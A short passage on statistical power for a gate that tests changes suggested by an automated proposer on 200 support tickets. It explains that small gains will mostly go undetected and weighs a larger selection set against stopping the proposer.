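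Before installing a strict gate, the company should check that the gate can detect improvements of the size it expects. If the proposer now finds gains of 2 points and the gate tests each change on 200 tickets, a single test at the 5% level will miss about four in five of those gains. A gate with an error budget will miss more. The company then needs a larger selection set, or it can stop the proposer and save the cost of the tests.
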